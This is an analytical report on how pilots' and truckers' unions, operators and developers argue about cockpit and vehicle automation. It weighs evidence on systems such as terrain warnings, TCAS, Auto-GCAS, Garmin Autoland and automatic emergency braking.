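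In 2025 IFALPA, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) and the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, took the matter to the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards. Their joint paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, says that the goal of automation must be safer flight and that it must serve as a resource for crews. A lone pilot would tire sooner, would have nobody to catch mistakes, and might collapse with nobody there to take over. Junior pilots would also spend less time working with experienced ones, who teach them much of the job, just as thousands of experienced pilots retire.

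The three federations want any change to improve safety. This is stricter than the usual regulatory test, an equivalent level of safety, which requires a new way of operating to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. EASA concluded in May 2025 that nobody could currently demonstrate even equivalence for eMCO. IFALPA went further and called the risks intolerable, but that doesn't follow, because a lack of proof that a proposal is safe doesn't prove it dangerous.

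In its 2021 paper, the European Cockpit Association asked why manufacturers who say their technology will make single-pilot cruise safer do not install it in two-pilot cockpits, where it would presumably help even more. This is a good argument against presenting single-pilot cruise as a safety measure. It is weaker against an airline that promises equal safety for less money, since two pilots plus new equipment would cost more than either alone.

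The unions are not entirely consistent about costs. The 2025 paper attributes eMCO to a wish to reduce labour costs and also predicts that it would raise airlines' costs. Both could be true if the airlines have miscalculated, but the federations give no figures.

Pilots have resisted a smaller crew before. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) opposed removing the engineer. A US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that safety did not require a third crew member, and airliners with two pilots went on to build an excellent safety record, which is a reason not to accept a union's forecast on authority alone. The comparison is limited, however, because removing the engineer still left one pilot to check the other.

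ALPA, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, campaigns under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". It launched the campaign in March 2023 with the ECA, IFALPA and the pilots' groups of the three big airline alliances, according to its *Multiplying Engagement* (2026). The union calls reduced crews a business decision disguised as innovation. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, says two well-trained and rested pilots will "always" be an airliner's most important safety feature, a position that no test result could change if he means it literally.

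The same union wants more technology in the cockpit. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In March 2026, ALPA (2026) urged Congress to require airliners to carry ADS-B In, which receives the position broadcasts that most aircraft in busy airspace already send. It shows nearby aircraft on a display and sounds an alert when one may be on a collision course.

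ALPA also welcomed a new rule on how aircraft near busy airports avoid helicopters. Previously, pilots could agree to keep clear of traffic they could see, but now controllers use radar to keep the aircraft apart. The union was therefore content for pilots to lose a task that people do unreliably, as long as both pilots stayed in the cockpit.

### Truck drivers are divided

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, an American union with 1.3 million members, includes many employed truck drivers. *Testimony of Cole Scandaglia* (Scandaglia, 2026), given to a Senate subcommittee in June, states that AI in transport should be "a supplement, not a replacement". The Teamsters support emergency braking on heavy trucks and electronic devices that replace paper logs of drivers' hours. Their affiliated locomotive engineers spent years calling for positive train control, a system that helps prevent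 collisions and derailments.

The Teamsters want to bargain over how employers introduce technology, for instance through joint technology committees. Drivers can catch problems that a designer misses, but only if their employer lets them act on what they find. Scandaglia, for example, considered route-planning software useful when it adds to a driver's judgement, but much less useful when the company disciplines drivers who depart from the software's instructions.

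His account of freight trains shows how a formal right to override automation can be of little use. Some railways require engineers to use Trip Optimizer, which works rather like cruise control, for as much as 95 percent of a journey. Engineers who override it more than management allows may face discipline. When the system fails or conditions become unusual, they have to take over with little warning, often in the hardest circumstances. The union, which doesn't oppose the software, wants a minimum amount of manual driving to preserve engineers' skills. Some pilots also recommend a minimum amount of manual flying for themselves.

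The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) represents about 150,000 truckers, mainly people who own the trucks they drive. It has opposed several devices that other groups promote as safety measures. *Testimony of Lewie Pugh* (Pugh, 2025) argues against speed limiters on the grounds that trucks moving more slowly than the surrounding traffic cause crashes. It also opposes side barriers that keep cars from sliding under trailers, and electronic identifiers, which OOIDA calls "trackers on truckers". OOIDA also opposes making emergency braking compulsory, though that is a different kind of protective system from these devices.

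*AEB mandate would 'jeopardize' truckers' safety, OOIDA says* (Schremmer, 2023) reported comments by OOIDA, a truckers' association, on a federal proposal to require automatic emergency braking on new heavy vehicles. OOIDA's main worry was false activation, in which an 80,000-pound truck brakes hard for no reason. Drivers told the agencies about trucks that braked for shadows under a bridge or for a vehicle slowing down on an exit ramp. OOIDA also complained that officials had not properly consulted truckers, although Congress had told them to. It wanted more performance tests and manufacturers' records of how they had dealt with false braking.

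That request is reasonable, because the agencies called their two proposed tests for false activation only a baseline. But OOIDA opposes any mandate until the technology is perfected, according to its magazine, Land Line. No protective system could meet that standard, and an imperfect one can still prevent far more crashes than it causes.

OOIDA's preferred alternative is better training. *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2021) calls it cheaper and more effective than "unproven technology", and Pugh has asked Congress to require at least 30 hours behind the wheel for new drivers. But training and emergency braking can both be worthwhile. Another Land Line article acknowledges that experienced drivers are still human and that some vehicle technology has made up for their weaknesses.

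Truckers' experience with electronic logs explains some of their suspicion. The government required the devices from December 2017 to stop drivers from exceeding their legal hours. Land Line points out that deaths in large-truck crashes rose in most of the following years, but this alone proves little because traffic and other drivers' behaviour also changed. A study by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) provides better evidence. It found that the mandate improved compliance with the hours rules but did not reduce crashes. Drivers at small companies also committed more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding, perhaps because they were trying to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

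The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represent trucking companies, defend the logs. Spear (2026), in *Statement of Chris Spear*, credited them with reducing both crashes and hours violations. The ATA also support compulsory emergency braking on heavy trucks, but not yet on medium-sized vehicles, because they consider the technology immature there. They object to the proposed performance standard because it would treat emergency braking "as a replacement for the driver". They think the system should give the driver more time, and that drivers could lose trust in it if it brakes too aggressively.

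Congress ordered the rule for heavy trucks in 2021. The agencies were still preparing a further proposal in July 2026, according to Overdrive's *Broker transparency, AEBs, EPA emissions*.

| | Mainly represents | Compulsory emergency braking on trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teamsters** | Employees | Support it on heavy trucks | Want binding safety rules and protection for jobs |
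| **OOIDA** | Drivers who own their trucks | Opposes it until the technology is much better | Opposes them without independent checks |
| **ATA** | Trucking companies | Support it on heavy trucks only | Support them and expect drivers to remain |

Differences in who pays for the equipment explain much of this pattern. Scandaglia noted that many Teamsters already drove trucks with emergency braking, which their employers had bought. A large fleet can spread the cost over many trucks, and a few bad experiences matter less to it. An owner-operator pays for the system and its repairs, and loses income whenever the truck is in the workshop.

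### Whether to take a company's word for it

OOIDA objects less to driverless trucks themselves than to the lack of proof that they are safe. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* explains that the association doesn't claim autonomous trucks should never exist. Land Line's *Don’t take the driverless trucking company’s word for it, OOIDA says* (2026) describes a March 2026 letter in which OOIDA opposed a House of Representatives bill that would have companies write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OOIDA objected that nobody in government would have to verify it.

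The association can point to two precedents. Federal officials let makers of electronic logs certify their own products, and have since declared nearly 300 devices non-compliant. They also let driving schools certify themselves and, according to Land Line's *Been there, done that, didn’t work*, recently removed about 550 of them for problems such as unqualified instructors and fake addresses. Both cases show that self-certification can admit products and schools that don't meet the rules. They don't show how common this would be among a few closely watched developers of driverless trucks, which have more to lose from a fatal crash than the owner of a fake school. But a wrongly certified 80,000-pound truck could also do far more damage than a faulty log.

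A dispute over roadside warnings shows that truckers do much more than drive. When a truck stops on the shoulder, the driver has ten minutes to place warning devices, such as triangles, around it, two of them about 100 feet away. A driverless truck can't do that, so Aurora, which operates such trucks, has asked for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Land Line's *OOIDA on driverless truck exemption* urges truckers to oppose the request. It would help regulators to know whether approaching drivers notice the beacons as early as the triangles, which researchers can measure without deciding whether driverless trucks are desirable.

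### European unions and private motorists

The European Transport Workers' Federation is the European arm of the ITF, which co-signed the pilots' paper on reduced crews. The federation and UITP, the international association of public transport operators, have agreed recommendations on digital technology in urban transport that call for early consultation and retraining of workers. Like the Teamsters, the federation treats how employers introduce a system as something to negotiate.

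Many private motorists, who have no driving job to lose, also prefer systems that protect drivers to systems that replace them. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American federation of motoring clubs, 61 percent of US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 13 percent said they would trust one. When asked what carmakers should prioritise, 78 percent chose better vehicle safety systems and 13 percent chose self-driving cars. Few of the respondents can have ridden in a driverless car, so these answers reflect attitudes more than experience.

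The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) governs motor sport and is also a federation of motoring clubs. Its European clubs have supported compulsory safety equipment on new cars. They have also campaigned, under the slogan "My Car My Data", for drivers to decide who may use the information their vehicles collect.

### How the developers answer

Airbus presents its work on cockpit automation as a continuation of the technology that has already made flying safer. In June 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus was working with the airline Cathay Pacific on single-pilot cruise in the A350. Christophe Cail, Airbus's chief test pilot, told Reuters that the company had shown for decades that it could improve safety by putting the latest technology in aircraft. Airbus has since flown a demonstrator called DragonFly, which can divert an A350 and land it if the crew can no longer fly. Such a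 system would partly answer the unions' objection that a lone pilot might collapse. It would also be useful with two pilots on board, as the ECA argues.

Supporters of eMCO also say that it would reduce fatigue because one pilot could sleep properly in a bunk while the other flew. The ECA replies that the purpose is to lengthen the working day. If airlines use the extra rest to justify a longer shift, a pilot may sleep more on board and still be just as tired at landing. Whether eMCO would reduce fatigue therefore depends on the duty limits regulators set for it, as well as on the aircraft.

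Merlin Labs, an American company, is developing software that does more of a pilot's work than a normal autopilot. In *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, Muntean describes a flight in a small Cessna on which the system understood a mock controller's spoken instructions and answered over the radio. The test pilot said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned to its new course. This fits the European unions' demand that a pilot start every action, though not their demand for a choice of options. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, said that human error still causes 80 percent of aviation accidents and that reducing it would be worthwhile. He said the aim was to put AI alongside pilots and that passenger flights without pilots were far away.

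Developers of driverless vehicles base their case on road deaths, of which there were about 39,000 in the United States in 2024. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association argues that removing human error would prevent many of these deaths. If so, delaying the technology would lead to more deaths. Waymo cited the nearly 500 people killed on Minnesota's roads in 2024 when it responded to a proposed Minneapolis ordinance that would require a person in every self-driving car. Waymo also cited the needs of women and disabled people, and the support of groups for blind people and of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, according to CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles*.

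Delaying the vehicles leads to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers. The number of road deaths shows how many lives could be saved, but not how many a particular vehicle would save. Crash rates can show that, and the association cites them.

The industry also denies that it wants to replace truckers. In Land Line's *Senate committee stresses need for autonomous framework* (2026), the association's chief executive, Jeff Farrah, says that today's truck drivers will be able to retire as truck drivers. That promise covers only people who already have the jobs, and it could be kept even if far fewer jobs remained when they left. Spear likewise predicted "an evolution—not an elimination" of the job, because livestock, oversize loads and difficult roads will continue to need drivers. He may be right, but such work wouldn't necessarily employ as many people as long motorway routes do.

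### Where the human-error figures come from

The developers often base their argument on the claim that people cause nearly all accidents. In aviation the usual figure is 80 percent. George gave CNN no source for it, and it doesn't come from a single definitive study. Boeing's *AERO* magazine printed a well-known version in 2007, which was that machines caused about 80 percent of accidents in the early days of flying and people caused 20 percent, and that the proportions have since reversed. That estimate counted air traffic controllers and mechanics as well as pilots, and replacing a pilot would not correct a mechanic's mistake.

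In 1996, the psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann put the share of accidents due "at least in part" to human error at 70 to 80 percent. Such accidents can have other causes too. If a crew mishandles a failed instrument, investigators may list both the failure and the crew's response. It also matters which flights a figure covers. Private flying has many more accidents than the airlines do, and most private aircraft have a single pilot. A percentage dominated by those accidents is very weak evidence about the effect of removing one of the two pilots from an airliner.

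The road figure of 94 percent has a clearer origin. From 2005 to 2007, investigators for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined 5,470 crashes, many of them while the vehicles were still at the scene. For each crash, they recorded a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. Santokh Singh's 2015 summary for the agency attributed this reason to a driver in an estimated 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the surroundings in 2 percent. The reason was unknown in the rest.

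Singh warned that the critical reason was not necessarily the cause of a crash and did not assign fault. If a badly placed sign hides a junction and a driver brakes too late, the late braking is the last failure before the crash. The crash therefore counts towards the 94 percent, although moving the sign might have prevented it. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, has criticised the use of the figure because it relieves everyone else of responsibility for making roads safer.

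A machine would not avoid every genuine human error. In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, re-examined the same crashes. They estimated that driverless cars would prevent about a third of them merely by seeing better than people and never being drunk or asleep. Many of the others involved decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, replied that such cars would also obey speed limits and other traffic laws, which would raise the share to about 72 percent. The two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how companies will program the cars. Neither includes the new kinds of crash that automated cars might cause.

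Another gap in accident statistics is that they record when people made things worse, but hardly ever when people prevented an accident. The ECA complained in 2021 that there was almost no data on how often pilots prevent accidents. Two invented sets of figures show how much this can matter. In both, crews have 100 accidents, 80 of them caused by their own errors.

| | Many hidden rescues | Few hidden rescues |
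|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations that the crew did not cause | 1,000 | 100 |
| Situations the crew resolves | 980 | 80 |
| Accidents the crew fails to prevent | 20 | 20 |
| Accidents the crew causes | 80 | 80 |
| Total accidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share due to human error | 80% | 80% |
| Situations a replacement must resolve to do equally well | 900 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the machine makes no errors of its own. In the first column, it must resolve 900 of the 1,000 dangerous situations to match the crew. In the second, it could fail in every dangerous situation and still do no worse, because replacing the crew would remove the 80 accidents they caused. If the machine also caused 50 accidents, it would have to resolve 950 situations in the first column and 50 in the second. Human error accounts for 80 percent of accidents in both columns, so we can't tell from this percentage which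 column describes real flying.

Observers on ordinary airline flights have found that crews manage a malfunction on about one flight in five, though most of these malfunctions would not have ended in a crash. Car drivers also prevent accidents by braking for other people's mistakes, but almost nobody records this.

### Jobs, pay, data and liability

Arguments about safety and jobs often appear in the same speech, but they can be separated. Pilots would still worry about fatigue and incapacitation if nobody lost any pay, and the Teamsters would still worry about employment if the machine had proved safer than the person. The concern about employment would be just as legitimate as one about safety, but it would call for different remedies, such as retraining or compensation.

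In August 2026, the California Teamsters sued several state agencies over rules for self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The union says the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (R Street Institute, 2026), a commentary on the lawsuit, calls the union's new course obstructionist. Neither the job estimate nor this criticism bears on whether the trucks are safe.

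Robin Wonsley, the council member who wrote the Minneapolis ordinance, cited safety risks, but "most importantly" the displacement of thousands of workers. The ordinance would require a person in each car who has a driving licence and earns at least the minimum wage. Waymo calls this a ban in disguise. The rule makes more sense as a way to preserve jobs than as a safety measure. Its safety benefit is doubtful because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours, but a company that must pay somebody to sit in each car has much less reason to automate it.

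Pilot organisations also want a say in how pilots' data is used. Airlines record flights to find safety problems, and pilots consent on the understanding that nobody will use the recordings against them or for profit. In their joint paper, the ECA and IFALPA insist on collective consent before anyone trains AI on this material, and on payment for the professionals who produced it. But elsewhere in the paper, they would forbid manufacturers to make any commercial use of pilots' data. Payment concerns who shares the gains, while confidentiality also protects safety, because pilots who fear misuse may stop reporting their mistakes.

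Trucking companies have their own interest in limiting liability, and the ATA backs a provision that would block lawsuits against them for failing to fit equipment beyond what federal standards require. The provision would give them legal certainty but weaken one incentive to install protective systems before the law requires them.

All the parties have money at stake. Fewer pilots would mean fewer union members, Airbus and Merlin hope to sell their systems, and Scandaglia calls the elimination of labour costs the main motive for driverless vehicles. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show who is right. The unions could be right that eMCO is motivated by money and still be wrong about its risks. ALPA's support for collision warnings doesn't prove that it is disinterested, because the airlines would pay for them.

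### Pilots and drivers compared

Pilots and professional drivers both dislike machines that wrongly overrule them, and both worry about losing skills. Pilots are better placed to resist because international rules make the captain the final authority on board. *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, a European Cockpit Association paper from August 2025, builds on this by calling the pilot the system's "safety conscience", someone who can refuse an unsafe flight whatever it costs the airline. A truck driver may also refuse to drive in dangerous conditions, but often does so alone, with a customer waiting and no pay for the delay.

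Pilots' unions are nearly unanimous, whereas truckers' organisations disagree with one another even about automatic emergency braking. Most airline pilots are employees and don't buy their equipment, but some truckers own their vehicles and would have to pay for a compulsory device, which affects their view of it.

Aviation and road transport also have very different safety records. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that pilots can reasonably ask anyone who wants to change the crew to prove first that the change is safe. Drivers' organisations can ask the same of driverless truck developers, but the developers can answer that tens of thousands of people already die on the roads every year with humans driving. The two also differ in crew size. eMCO would still leave one pilot, whereas a truck driver usually works alone, so replacing the driver leaves nobody in the cab to correct the automation.

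## How well does automation built to prevent accidents work?

Protective systems work best against accidents that a computer can predict from a few measurements and avoid with one standard manoeuvre. Emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle ahead, but it is much less effective at preventing collisions with pedestrians. Airliners with modern terrain warnings rarely hit mountains. Badly designed automation of this kind can also cause fatal accidents. In 2018 and 2019, software that Boeing had added to improve the handling of its 737 MAX forced down the noses of two airliners, and the crashes killed 346 people.

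### Warning a crew about the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into a hill or the sea because they don't know how close it is, usually at night or in cloud. This is called controlled flight into terrain. The first ground proximity warning systems, which large airliners have carried since the 1970s, used a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground or water directly below. If the ground was rising quickly towards the aircraft, a recorded voice told the crew to pull up. The system could not detect a steep mountainside ahead until the aircraft was almost over it, which was often too late.

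The enhanced version, introduced in the 1990s, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the world's terrain, tall obstacles and runways. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), guidance from the airlines' trade association, explains that the computer continuously projects two envelopes ahead of the aircraft. If the ground is inside the caution envelope, the crew should correct the flight path. If it is inside the warning envelope, they should disconnect the autopilot, apply full thrust and climb as steeply as the aircraft can without stalling. At night or in cloud, they should act before checking whether the alert is right.

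The airlines' rate of terrain accidents fell by 89 percent, from 0.18 per million flight hours in 1999 to 0.02, according to an Airbus study cited by NBAA, the American business aviation association. In *SE001*, Potter (2006) told a US aviation safety team that no US-registered aeroplane with the enhanced system had so far had a terrain accident.

A later exception was a UPS cargo aircraft that hit trees short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, in August 2013, killing both pilots. The crew heard a "sink rate" caution about 250 feet above the ground. The captain began to slow the descent and both pilots reported seeing the runway, but the aircraft was still descending at about 1,000 feet per minute. Newer software would have given an earlier alert, but investigators could not say whether the pilots would have reacted strongly enough to it.

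The Birmingham crash is one of nine accidents that IATA's *CFIT* (2016) examined in detail, out of 67 terrain accidents that killed 1,346 people worldwide from 2005 to 2014. It found no case of a warning system malfunctioning, though one aircraft did not have one. Some crews had time to escape but reacted late or too gently. In other cases, the alert came too late or not at all, because engineers have to make the system less sensitive near a runway, where every normal flight approaches the ground. One aircraft hit the sea close to the runway without meeting the conditions for an alert. These nine accidents can't be used to estimate how often terrain warnings fail.

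### How much of the improvement is due to the warnings

The fall in terrain accidents since 1999 does not show how much terrain warnings helped, because much else changed in the same years. FlightGlobal attributes the airlines' better safety record to a combination of changes, including more reliable engines, clearer cockpit displays, teamwork training and terrain warnings.

Airbus' *Accident Rates* compares generations of aircraft instead of years. The rate of fatal terrain accidents is 87 percent lower in the generation that introduced electronic displays, flight-management computers and modern terrain warnings than in the previous one. Airbus credits all three together, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Older aircraft may also fly for airlines that have less money for training and maintenance, which could explain part of the difference.

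Researchers can better estimate a device's effect by comparing the accidents it is meant to prevent with accidents it could not have prevented. Suppose that other kinds of accident fell by 60 percent (an invented figure) while terrain accidents fell by 89 percent. Without the warnings, terrain accidents might also have fallen by 60 percent, to 40 percent of their old rate. They actually fell to 11 percent, so the warnings would have prevented 1 − 0.11/0.40, or about 72 percent, of the terrain accidents that would otherwise have remained.

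This estimate assumes that the other improvements reduced all kinds of accident equally. Better displays probably did more to prevent crashes into terrain than accidents such as engine fires, and if so, even 72 percent is too high. Timing can also exaggerate a device's effect, because governments often require one after a run of bad accidents, and better years tend to follow such a run anyway. The warnings probably still account for a large share of the improvement, since they supply the information that crews in these accidents lack.

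### Keeping aircraft apart

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) relies on replies from nearby transponders rather than a map. It queries the transponders about once a second. The delay before a reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the reply contains that aircraft's altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time until the two aircraft are closest.

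Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or one nautical mile every four seconds. At cruising altitude, TCAS warns the crew with "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the aircraft would meet, when they are 12 miles apart. If they keep converging, it gives a command such as "climb, climb" with about 35 seconds left, at just under 9 miles. The command is always vertical because TCAS measures altitude much more accurately than direction. When both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate by data link so that one is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre, and their response is the most important single factor in how well TCAS works, according to the joint airline and air traffic guidance described in SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA* (2023).

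Collisions between airliners and light aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed a total of 226 people. American airliners had to carry the collision-avoidance system TCAS by the end of 1993, and no large American airliner was in a fatal mid-air collision from then until January 2025, when one collided near Washington. These counts can't show how much TCAS contributed, because such collisions were already too rare and air traffic control improved over the same period. Engineers therefore estimate its value mainly by simulating large numbers of encounters between aircraft.

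The Washington collision happened at about 300 feet. TCAS gives no commands that close to the ground, where an order to descend could be fatal, so the airliner's crew heard only "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the impact. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is not transmitting. In 2006, an airliner and a business jet collided over the Amazon after the business jet's transponder stopped transmitting, and 154 people died.

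Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002, even though TCAS worked on both. A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while technicians had parts of the radar and telephone systems out of service. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

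The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had commanded. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so two crews could reasonably disagree about which instruction took priority. The rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller instructs them otherwise. Later TCAS software is also better at detecting when one aircraft is not following its command, and can then reverse the other aircraft's command.

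The Überlingen collision is hard to reconcile with the position of the pilots' federations, which want AI systems to offer several options and leave the choice to the crew. If each crew in a near-collision chose freely, both might decide to climb. TCAS protects them because the computers on the two aircraft coordinate and give each crew a single instruction.

### When the system flies the escape itself

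A warning may not prevent an accident if the pilot hesitates, disbelieves it or is unconscious. In 2007 Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who led the development of terrain warnings, argued for research on systems that would recover the aircraft automatically. He cited accidents in which crews received a warning but waited too long, ignored it or responded wrongly. According to AeroSafety World (2008), he expected airlines and pilots to accept such systems only after they had worked reliably on millions of flights.

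Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground to prevent collisions. Such collisions account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The designers of the Air Force's ground collision avoidance system wanted it first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which runs the service's fighter units, states the second aim as a requirement that the system activate only when necessary to avoid hitting the ground. That aim ranks above preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

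Auto-GCAS takes control of the aircraft only at the last moment. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path, with a small margin, is about to touch the ground.

A simplified calculation shows why the timing matters. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. Of the 5 g pull, about 1 g supports the aircraft's weight and 4 g bends its path into a curve of radius v²/4g, or about 1,600 metres. Levelling out takes r(1 − cos 30°), or roughly 210 metres of height. If the aircraft needs another second to roll upright, the recovery takes about 340 metres. A system that triggered two seconds earlier would step in at almost 600 metres and interrupt many dives that the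 pilot had under control.

Defence Blog reports that Auto-GCAS needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee pilot who lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived because the system flew the recovery.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and states that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. Both counts come from organisations that helped to develop the system. They don't show how often it failed to prevent a crash, and counting a save requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but harder when an alert pilot might have pulled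 up half a second later.

Garmin's Autoland, for light aircraft, has to control the aircraft for much longer because it must finish the flight. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported its first emergency use, on 20 December 2025 in Colorado. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air from Aspen without passengers and climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically once the cabin air became too thin (The Air Current). The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed, and nobody was hurt.

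The system's automated messages wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated. In a statement carried by AIN, the operator said the crew "consciously elected to preserve and use all available tools" in an unpredictable emergency. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* quotes the operator calling this a "conservative judgment". The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*).

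The crew's choice was sensible, since a lack of oxygen impairs judgement before the person notices. The choice also meant that two capable pilots supervised a system designed for emergencies in which nobody on board can fly. The false message did no apparent harm, but controllers may handle a flight differently if they believe its pilot has collapsed. One successful landing is also weak evidence of reliability. Even a system that works only 5 percent of the time could succeed on its first use, so flight tests provide stronger evidence.

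### How emergency braking chooses its moment

Like TCAS, an emergency braking system divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary one 28 metres away will hit it in two seconds. As that time runs down, a typical system gives a warning, then brakes lightly, and finally brakes hard if the driver has not reacted. The system must also determine whether the object is a vehicle in the car's path and whether the driver is already steering round it.

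Braking as early as possible would prevent the most collisions, but drivers often approach another car quickly before changing lane, so some of that braking would be unnecessary. Swerving takes about the same time at any speed, perhaps 0.9 seconds, while stopping takes longer at higher speeds. To stop just short of a stationary car, braking must begin when the time to collision is v/2a, where v is the car's speed and a its deceleration. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, this is 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.9 seconds at 110 km/h.

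In town, an automatic braking system can wait until the driver no longer has time to swerve and still stop the car before a collision. On a motorway, a system that waited that long would only slow the car from 110 to about 80 km/h before it hit a stationary car, and a crash at that speed could still kill. Engineers can make the system brake earlier, but it would then brake more often when the driver didn't need it to.

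### What happened on the roads

Crashes are common enough for researchers to compare cars with and without a system in the same years, which avoids much of the difficulty with before-and-after figures. The largest comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses it. MITRE announced the first results from the current data set in January 2025 (*Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*), and a study of injuries followed in November.

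PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used equipment records from nine carmakers, covering 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The researchers matched these with police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes. Because they did not know how far each car had travelled, they substituted for mileage the number of times cars were hit from behind, which a car's own emergency braking should not affect.

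Suppose that cars without the system ran into the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and were hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with it ran into the vehicle ahead 500 times and were hit from behind 1,000 times. The system would appear to have halved the rate of running into the vehicle ahead. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. They lowered the estimates for the newest models because new cars tend to crash less anyway.

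| Severity | Emergency braking: fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Pedestrian emergency braking: fewer crashes into pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" includes only those with at least a possible injury. The smaller effect on the worst rear-end crashes is consistent with the limits of braking, since many of them happen at speeds too high for a late intervention to stop the car. PARTS had too few cases to estimate the effect on deaths alone.

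Emergency braking has improved. It prevented 45.5 percent of rear-end crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. It was less effective in bad weather and for older drivers. The PARTS data showed only whether the factory had fitted a system, not whether it was on at the time of the crash. The figures therefore include any cars in which it was off, and a system that is always on would probably prevent more of these crashes.

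The method may also slightly overstate the benefit of emergency braking. If a car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it, the crash counts as exposure rather than harm. In the invented example, 50 extra crashes of this kind would raise the apparent benefit from 50 to 52 percent.

Carmakers help direct PARTS and have an interest in good results, but insurance industry researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) got similar figures with a different method. Using crashes per registered vehicle in 25 states, they found that emergency braking cut the rate at which pickups ran into other vehicles by 43 percent (F&I and Showroom). In an earlier IIHS study, from 2017, cars that only warned the driver had 27 percent fewer of these crashes, and cars that also braked automatically had 50 percent fewer.

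PARTS found a similar but smaller difference for single-car crashes in which the car drifts off the road. A lane-departure warning alone produced no statistically significant reduction in these crashes. Adding steering that nudges the car back into its lane reduced them by about 5 percent.

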